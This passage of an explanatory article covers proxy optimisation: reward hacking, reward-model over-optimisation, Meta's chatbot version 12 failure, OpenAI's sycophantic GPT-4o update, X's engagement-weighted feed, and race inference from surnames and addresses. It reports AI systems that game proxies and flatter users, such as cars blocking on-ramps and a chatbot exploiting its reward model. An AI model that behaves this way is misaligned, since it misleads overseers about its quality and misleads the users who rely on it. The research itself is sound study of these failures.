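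### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this failure, *reward hacking*, relative to ordinary behaviour, which it calls the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

One test simulates a motorway where a few self-driving cars help to regulate the traffic. The true goal is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under normal driving, but the cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which counts commuting time as a penalty, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

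Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let χ² (chi-squared divergence) measure how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. With both gains measured in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

In the example with three answers, a chatbot that always gives A has a χ² of 1.04 and a proxy gain of 0.97. The formula guarantees that quality improves by at least 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1.00. A chatbot that always gives C has a larger proxy gain, 1.25, but its χ² is 49 because C was so rare. The lower limit on the change in quality is then −2.39 standard deviations, which rules out very little, and quality falls by 2.19.

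The formula suggests training a system on its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from ordinary behaviour. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, training with the best version of this penalty beat the base policy, while training with no penalty did much worse than the base policy. However, they chose the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, which developers who have only a proxy cannot do.

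### Reward models

A *reward model* is trained to score another model's outputs, and developers then train that other model to raise its score. Chatbot developers typically show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train the reward model to predict these choices. The reward model then stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to use at every step of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an over-optimised chatbot learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted, but rarely breaks down completely.

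Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a chatbot against them, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the chatbot generated n answers and kept the one with the best score, the gold score closely followed the formula

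gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from the original ones. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on up to 60,000.

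Independent normal errors cannot produce this decline, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models' errors must be of another kind. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Much like stopping early, a KL penalty prevented some of the decline but did not raise the gold score at any given distance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data allows developers to go. They treat the possible answers as random draws from a bell curve, much like the items in the selection example, and find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

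√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original chatbot brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Data helps slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M and so raises the limit by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

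In these experiments, a reward model takes the place of people and is also a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar setup and found that a chatbot could also exploit the larger model they treated as the true reward.

### Version 12 of Meta's chatbot

Meta has published unusually detailed results from real users in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, which it measured in week-long trials that randomly assigned users to the new or current version. It measured both "breadth", how regularly people used the chatbot, and "depth", how much they used it if they used it at all.

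Training cannot optimise these figures directly, so the team trained reward models on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. It then tested each new version by its *win rate*, the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% under the reward model for user traffic, but 43.7% under the one for internal traffic. In the trial with real users, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

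Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. Later versions raised engagement again, but a limit based on one failure is only a rough guide. The team also found that version 12 overused emojis. Emojis alone probably do not explain the failure, because their use had already jumped in version 11, one of the most successful versions.

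### What a thumbs-up records

Meta's team also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up. In a small study, the thumbs-up model's scores largely agreed with the main reward model's and rose across versions 7 to 12. The model looked like a reasonable proxy by the standard of Laidlaw and colleagues. The team still judged it unsuitable for training the chatbot directly, because a thumbs-up also depended on several things besides the quality of the reply.

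A thumbs-up partly reflected whether the conversation was ending, because users often gave one as they were leaving, when replies tend to contain thanks, good wishes and flattery. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it to the full answer that followed, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful questions. The proportion of positive reactions varied between types of conversation, such as romantic role play and requests for images. The model could therefore predict a thumbs-up from the type of conversation, without assessing the reply. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

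A scoring bonus for a type of conversation doesn't affect comparisons between replies to the same message, because every reply receives it, but it can distort comparisons across conversations. Meta's main reward model, for example, gave lower scores to longer conversations whatever their quality. When Meta's team searched for difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average scores, it picked four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

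Unwanted behaviour can also come from sources other than the reward model. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Why most versions still raised engagement

Of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch, seven increased both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. This is good evidence that optimising a proxy does not always backfire, and it fits the theory, in which value usually rises before it falls. Meta took small steps and collected new data after each one.

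The new data seem to have been important. In later batches of interactive chats, reward models predicted annotators' choices correctly only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They improved once the team trained them on the new batch. In another trial, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older versions.

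Some of the gains had other causes. Adding image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and letting the chatbot decide when to send an image was the main reason for a further 2.1% in version 10. The chatbot also lost some ability in areas that engagement does not measure. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, while the general-purpose model Meta had built it from scored 68.0%. But the chatbot became much better at following the instructions for its character, with violations falling from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

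The seven successes therefore show that a reward model can keep predicting engagement if developers keep renewing it and do not optimise against it too strongly. Engagement is itself a proxy for benefit to users, so these successes do not establish that users were better off.

### Flattery as a result of feedback

OpenAI had a more public failure with user feedback. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

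The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

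Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such a signal can increase agreement with users' mistakes. Answers that agree with a false belief and answers that correct it are like the two groups in the selection example. If the reward model tends to score agreement higher, even slightly, optimisation will magnify the difference. When the system generates N answers and keeps the best, the change in the share that agree is exactly

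N × Cov(agreement, U^(N−1))

where U is an answer's rank in the reward model's scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, while the weight of an average answer is practically zero. What matters is therefore which answers dominate the very top of the ranking.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Optimising for the reward by picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the chatbot more sycophantic on these questions, where the reward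 models favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

Other evidence suggests that this bias is often small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In one collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. They were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 points in another, so the bias depends heavily on who gives the feedback and what developers ask them to judge.

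These findings count against the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they do not contradict Shapira and colleagues, because they describe the data before optimisation, and strict selection can turn a small advantage into a large one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a source of sycophancy that needs no further training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

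Users may not want more flattery even if they reward it in the moment. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions, some with advice from an ordinary chatbot and some with advice from one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. A comparison of 102 other models showed no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. This fits OpenAI's explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

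## Does engagement measure what people want from a feed?

Developers also train social media feeds on short-term feedback in the form of *engagement*, which is users' recorded behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Anyone who uses engagement to judge what people want is relying on *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from behaviour, rather than *stated preferences*, which people give when asked. Studies of X suggest that the two often agree, but that they differ over political posts and over replies, which people write in anger as well as in approval.

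### From candidate posts to a ranked list

In August 2026, X published the code behind its "For You" feed together with the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, describes what happens when a user opens the feed:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. A retrieval model finds others by comparing a numerical summary of the user, which reflects recent activity, with numerical summaries of posts.
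2. A ranking model makes about 60 predictions for each candidate. Most are the chance that this user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, muting its author or reporting it. Others are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals and sorts the posts. For example, it takes a quarter off the score of a post from an account the user does not follow, and more than a third off an author's second post. It selects 50 posts and shows 35.

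Developers train the ranking model on what users did with earlier posts, so each action is a separate proxy label.

Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the weights X gives to predicted actions. Copying a post's link counts 20, against 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Marking a post "not interested" counts −43.2, and reporting it counts −234. The weights apply to predictions about one user, not to actions other people have already taken. Many people wrongly concluded when the figures came out that a single report cancels 468 likes. The weights also compensate for rarity. According to a comment in the code, they reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, so a reply weight ten times the like weight does not mean that X values a reply ten times as much.

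The table uses invented probabilities to apply four of the weights to two posts, a friend's holiday photograph and a taunt from a politician the user dislikes.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the photograph | Chance for the taunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 3% |
| Repost | 1.0 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reply | 5.0 | 1% | 5% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Total score | | 0.166 | 0.227 |

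The taunt ranks higher, although the user is almost seven times as likely to like the photograph. Replies contribute 0.25 to the taunt's score and likes only 0.015. The taunt would fall below the photograph if the chance of a "not interested" click rose from 0.1% to 0.25%, but a user who is easily drawn into arguments may never click it. With the 2023 reply weight of 13.5 and the other weights unchanged, the taunt would score 2.6 times as much as the photograph.

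X has since changed this part of the formula. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", or posts that provoke angry reactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that X had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by boosting the reply term for friends' posts, but he gave no data, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. In the published code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post when the user and the post's author follow each other. This would raise the photograph's score to 0.316 and put it first, so a single number that somebody at the company chose can determine which post ranks highest.

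### The case for relying on behaviour

Engagement has advantages over asking people what they want. Every visit to a feed produces data on behaviour, whereas few users answer surveys or press buttons such as "show less". A model needs many examples from a person to learn their tastes across thousands of subjects. Reading a post also takes time that could have gone to something else, whereas people can tell a researcher that they prefer serious journalism to gossip without giving anything up.

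Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, because stated preferences may fail to predict what people do and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. They also cite randomised trials inside Twitter, in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one. If the ranked feed mostly showed people things they did not want, one would expect them to use it less.

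However, time on the platform is itself a form of engagement, so the trials partly confirm that the system does what its developers trained it to do. People may also keep returning to something they would rather use less. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations of what people actually wanted with recommendations of what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to click on the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

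Platforms' own experience also suggests that behaviour doesn't show everything users want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already train models to predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. If engagement already contained everything that predicts whether people return, adding the predicted survey answers would not improve retention. X's "not interested" button also lets users state a preference. Since platforms already use both behaviour and stated preferences, the practical choice is how much weight to give each.

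### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference directly in February 2023. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement-ranked feed would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed is a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets however the platform ranks them.

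Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the side they opposed or the side they supported, and said how the tweet made them feel about each side. Finally, for each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it.

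The engagement-ranked tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

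Participants reported feeling happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Happiness rose by 0.12 standard deviations and anger by 0.27. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because Twitter tests its rankings for their effect on whether users return.

Participants' answers about what they wanted to see were also mixed. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, which gives the defenders of engagement some support. But that is a very small gain for a system that can draw on far more tweets and a long record of each user's behaviour, while the chronological feed just shows the newest tweets from accounts the user follows. For political tweets, participants rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower.

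Participants might have misjudged an author's tone, particularly an opponent's, so the researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, to rate the tweets. Its ratings led to the same broad conclusions. The sample is a more serious limitation, because participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% of the Twitter users in a national election survey). The study also captured only brief snapshots of each feed, under a formula that X has since changed.

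### A feed that shows people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked one. It was also less partisan and hostile.

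People asked for a feed that was calmer but also agreed with them. Most of the improvement in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because attacks on the participant's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The simulated feed and the engagement feed did not differ significantly in their effect on how participants felt about the two sides.

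The tilt may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. An engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents. Many tweets are tied because there are only three possible scores, so this rule can change much of the selection. It greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the participant's own side. A designer who ranks tweets by stated preferences can therefore pursue other goals too, but still has to choose them.

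An earlier study of Facebook, which Milli and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. One possible explanation is that people favour their own race or religion partly out of habit, but favour their own political side deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect will reduce the racial and religious bias but not the political one.

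### Likes match people's values, but replies may not

A person's rating of a single tweet depends on the mood and news of the day. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead asked people about their basic values. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and used a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring for others, tradition, security and the protection of nature. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values expressed in each post.

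The team then looked only at posts from accounts each person followed and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This separates the effect of ranking from the effect of adding posts by strangers, which the comparison by Milli and colleagues does not do. X's algorithm was more likely to show posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and less likely to show posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

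Epstein and colleagues compared these patterns with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, so they had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The correlation with the values that the algorithm favoured was −0.15, which is weak but means that, on average, the ranking worked against people's stated values even among accounts they had chosen. Participants noticed some of this mismatch but underestimated it.

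The team also recorded which posts people liked, reposted and replied to in the following 24 hours.

| Correlation with the users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

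Likes and reposts agreed with stated values for members of both parties, which is evidence against the idea that behaviour in general is a poor guide to what people care about. Replies were the exception, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch because users, particularly Democrats, reply to posts that offend them and X's algorithm learns to show them more of the same. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the algorithm weights them heavily. If all the other engagement had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total under the 2023 weights, which value a reply at 27 times a like, and about 42% under the August 2026 weights.

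The explanation is plausible but unproven. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* calls the reply weighting "the smoking gun", whereas the paper says the mechanism still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is thin. The team had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of the 961 were replies. X may also have used different weights in autumn 2024 from those it published in 2023.

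The method cannot show that the algorithm learned each person's dislikes. Epstein and colleagues estimated one overall pattern of amplification and compared it with each user's values. The correlation could be negative because the algorithm favours the same values for everyone, and most users happen to rank those values low. The paper includes some evidence for this. Across the whole platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to Republicans' values. An algorithm that learned from everyone's engagement could therefore suit Republicans better even if no user's angry replies affected their own feed.

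The partisan difference is better established. A second, preregistered study again found a clear gap between the parties, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The claim that X's algorithm works against its users' values is therefore well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans.

A feed can also rank posts directly by users' stated values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* presents a system that lets users choose how much weight to give each value, uses a language model to label the values in each post, and reorders the feed to match. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could create echo chambers, a risk that also appeared in the simulated feed based on stated preferences.

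X's feed is an imperfect test of engagement ranking because its owner can change it for reasons other than engagement and outsiders cannot control it. On Bluesky, a smaller network that lets anyone build a feed, researchers wrote their own algorithms and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them around the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Engagement ranking can therefore amplify contentious posts even when a platform's owner does not influence the feed.

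### Does the feed change people's politics?

Evidence that a feed selects angrier posts does not show that those posts change anyone's opinions. Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues felt worse about the other side immediately after reading a tweet, but that feeling may not have lasted.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested for longer-term effects in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

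Switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political opinions more conservative. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

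Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The difference on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because the comparison involved about three times as many people as the other one. The result matches a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

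Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from them. If this explanation is right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will underestimate its influence. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have been easier to influence for some other reason. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not adjust for personality.

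The experiment found no effect in either direction on which party people supported or on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. But in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed affective polarisation by moving posts with antidemocratic or hostile partisan content up or down in users' feeds, which was a more targeted change than switching between two complete feeds.

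The findings also do not show that the algorithm harmed users. Life satisfaction did not change, and a more conservative opinion does not harm the person who holds it. The political concern is that a company that ranks posts can shift users' opinions on public questions without their asking for it or noticing. The experiment supports this concern for X in 2023, but it tested the whole algorithm at once, so the shift cannot be attributed to engagement ranking alone.

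The experiment also supports part of the case for engagement, because the algorithmic feed held people's attention. Those who switched to it were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of X than those who stayed on the chronological feed, though it did not make them more satisfied with their lives.

### Posts that attract clicks and make people worse off

If engagement measured what people want, hiding the posts they engage with would leave them worse off. A team of economists tested this with toxic posts, as one of them explained in ProMarket. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of these users. The extension hid any text that an algorithm estimated at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

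Hiding these posts reduced engagement. On Facebook, people spent about 9% less time per day and saw and clicked on fewer ads. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. People who saw less toxic content also wrote less toxic posts.

A defender of engagement could argue that use fell because people missed something they valued. To test this, the team ran a second experiment with 4,120 people that measured interest and welfare separately. They showed participants posts with different levels of toxicity and recorded who clicked to see the comments. They then asked how much money each person would require to do a later task that involved reading similar posts. Someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

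People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The effect on welfare was mixed, and some of the toxic posts made people worse off. Curiosity can therefore make people engage more with posts that they would want to be paid extra to read again. Participants' answers affected what they could earn, so this is more direct evidence of a gap between engagement and welfare than a survey about values would be. It does not show that toxic posts usually make people worse off, or that the people who spent less time on Facebook benefited.

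The field experiment also bears on the theory that a feed quickly learns from each user's hostile reactions. The extension hid toxic posts from some users, who could then no longer react to them. An algorithm that learned quickly from individual behaviour should have begun to select fewer such posts for those users, but over the six weeks the platforms kept selecting as much toxic content for them as for everyone else. The algorithm may learn more slowly, or from reactions that the extension didn't prevent. Still, the result fits better with an algorithm that favours provocative posts for everyone than with one that quickly adapts to each user's anger.

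## Why does deleting a protected attribute not delete the information?

Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs usually leaves much of the information in place, because other features contain it too. Computer scientists call this duplication *redundant encoding*. Deleting the attribute, an approach called *fairness through unawareness*, does guarantee that two people whose records are otherwise identical get the same score.

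An appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness*, an early account of the problem by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), lists ways to discriminate. One is to replace an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. The best-known example is redlining, the denial of loans to whole neighbourhoods, generally because their residents are poor or not White. The substitution can also happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Dwork and colleagues argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a gay man's Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that he is gay, because the information is spread across months or years of activity.

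Barocas and Selbst (2014) made a related argument for lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) summarises it as five ways a system can unintentionally discriminate, one of which is through proxies. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) called fairness through unawareness ineffective because of redundant encodings, and cited a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues for the point.

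### How weak cues add up

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population. The odds that a random person belongs to it are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that five features are each twice as common inside the group as outside it, and that they are independent of one another both among members and among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, each feature that a person has doubles the odds. For someone with all five, the odds are

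0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.25 × 32 = 8

which is a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

If five features each occur in 40% of the group and 20% of everyone else, only about 1% of the group have all five. But lacking a feature makes membership less likely, so a model can learn something about everyone. The AUC for predicting membership is 0.60 with one such feature, 0.75 with five and about 0.99 with fifty. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the real example of visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such cues, which together reveal more than a single visit does.

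A model trained without the attribute can then come close to one trained with it. As in the height example in the first section, the model predicts the average label among people who share the same features. That average is a mixture:

prediction = P(member) × (average label for members) + P(non-member) × (average label for non-members)

where every term is for people with those features. Suppose the label is loan default and that, among people with the same features, 20% of members and 10% of non-members default. If the features revealed nothing about membership, the model would predict 12% for everyone. For someone with all five cues, it predicts 8/9 × 20% + 1/9 × 10%, or 18.9%, which is nearly what it would predict for a known member. The one in nine people with these features who do not belong to the group get the same 18.9%.

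Redundant encoding has no effect when members and non-members with the same features have the same average label, because the mixture then gives the same prediction whatever the probability of membership.

### When the cues overlap

Real features are seldom independent. If the five features always occurred together, the last four would add nothing to the first, and the odds would rise only to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If the information they carried overlapped only partly, the first might double the odds and each of the others multiply them by 1.2, giving a probability of about 51%.

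In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of overlapping information in the health records of 5.2 million American patients. They trained a model to predict patients' self-reported race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They then added more than 1,000 features, including age, insurance, vital signs, diagnoses and medical procedures. The AUC, averaged over racial and ethnic groups, rose only from 0.893 to 0.907.

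The small gain is more striking because the team deliberately included diagnoses known to differ by race. But some obvious clues were mostly missing. For example, the records seem to give a preferred language for only about 15% of patients. The study is good evidence against the idea that a model can always identify race if it has enough data. It does not show that deleting race is enough to remove the information, because names and addresses alone revealed a great deal.

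It is also hard to guess which features reveal the most about a protected attribute. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of mortgage applications in Boston in which the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did. A lender that removed only the ZIP code would have kept the stronger proxy.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Weerts and colleagues (2024) call a single feature that reveals the protected attribute a *simple proxy*, and a set of features that jointly reveal it a *complex proxy*. American regulators and lenders deliberately use one complex proxy, surname and address together, to estimate race. Many lenders do not collect data on race, or are legally barred from doing so, so anyone checking their decisions for racial discrimination has to estimate it.

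The usual method for inferring race from surname and location is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). According to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023), it provided part of the basis for a $98 million settlement between US authorities and the lender Ally Financial over racially biased lending. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a case study from Los Angeles, uses an improved version because California does not record voters' race.

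*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) sets out the calculation, which needs only public census data. For each racial group, the analyst multiplies two numbers:

(share of people with this surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group's members who live in this area)

Dividing each group's product by the sum of all the products gives the probability for that group. The table shows this calculation for a person named Smith in one small census area, using example figures from Cheng and colleagues.

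| Group | Share of people named Smith | Members living in the area, per million | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.9% | 5.1 | 3.62 | 79% |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.7% |
| Native American | 0.9% | 89 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Hispanic | 2.4% | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| Other | 2.2% | 5.0 | 0.11 | 2.4% |

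Based on the surname alone, this person is far more likely to be Black than Native American. Adding the address reverses that, because a relatively large share of the country's Native Americans live in the area.

Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if surname and address are independent within each racial group. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that once we know someone is White, learning that their surname is Smith must not help us predict where they live. Greengard and Gelman give a counterexample. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese.

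To isolate the error caused by this assumption, Greengard and Gelman ran BISG on Florida's voter list, which records race, and took all the inputs from the list itself. The method still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. Their correction adjusts the estimates until they match known totals, such as the number of people with each surname in each county. In a separate test against Florida's 2020 voter list, it reduced the average error from 10% to 4%.

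Names and addresses can leak more information about race than BISG's errors suggest. Cheng and colleagues gave a machine-learning model the same name and address information as a version of BISG that also uses first names. The AUC, averaged over groups, rose from 0.861 to 0.912. Their model received race as a label, which a lender's model does not, but the comparison shows that the inputs contain more information than the standard formula extracts.

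### Why averages miss a revealing value

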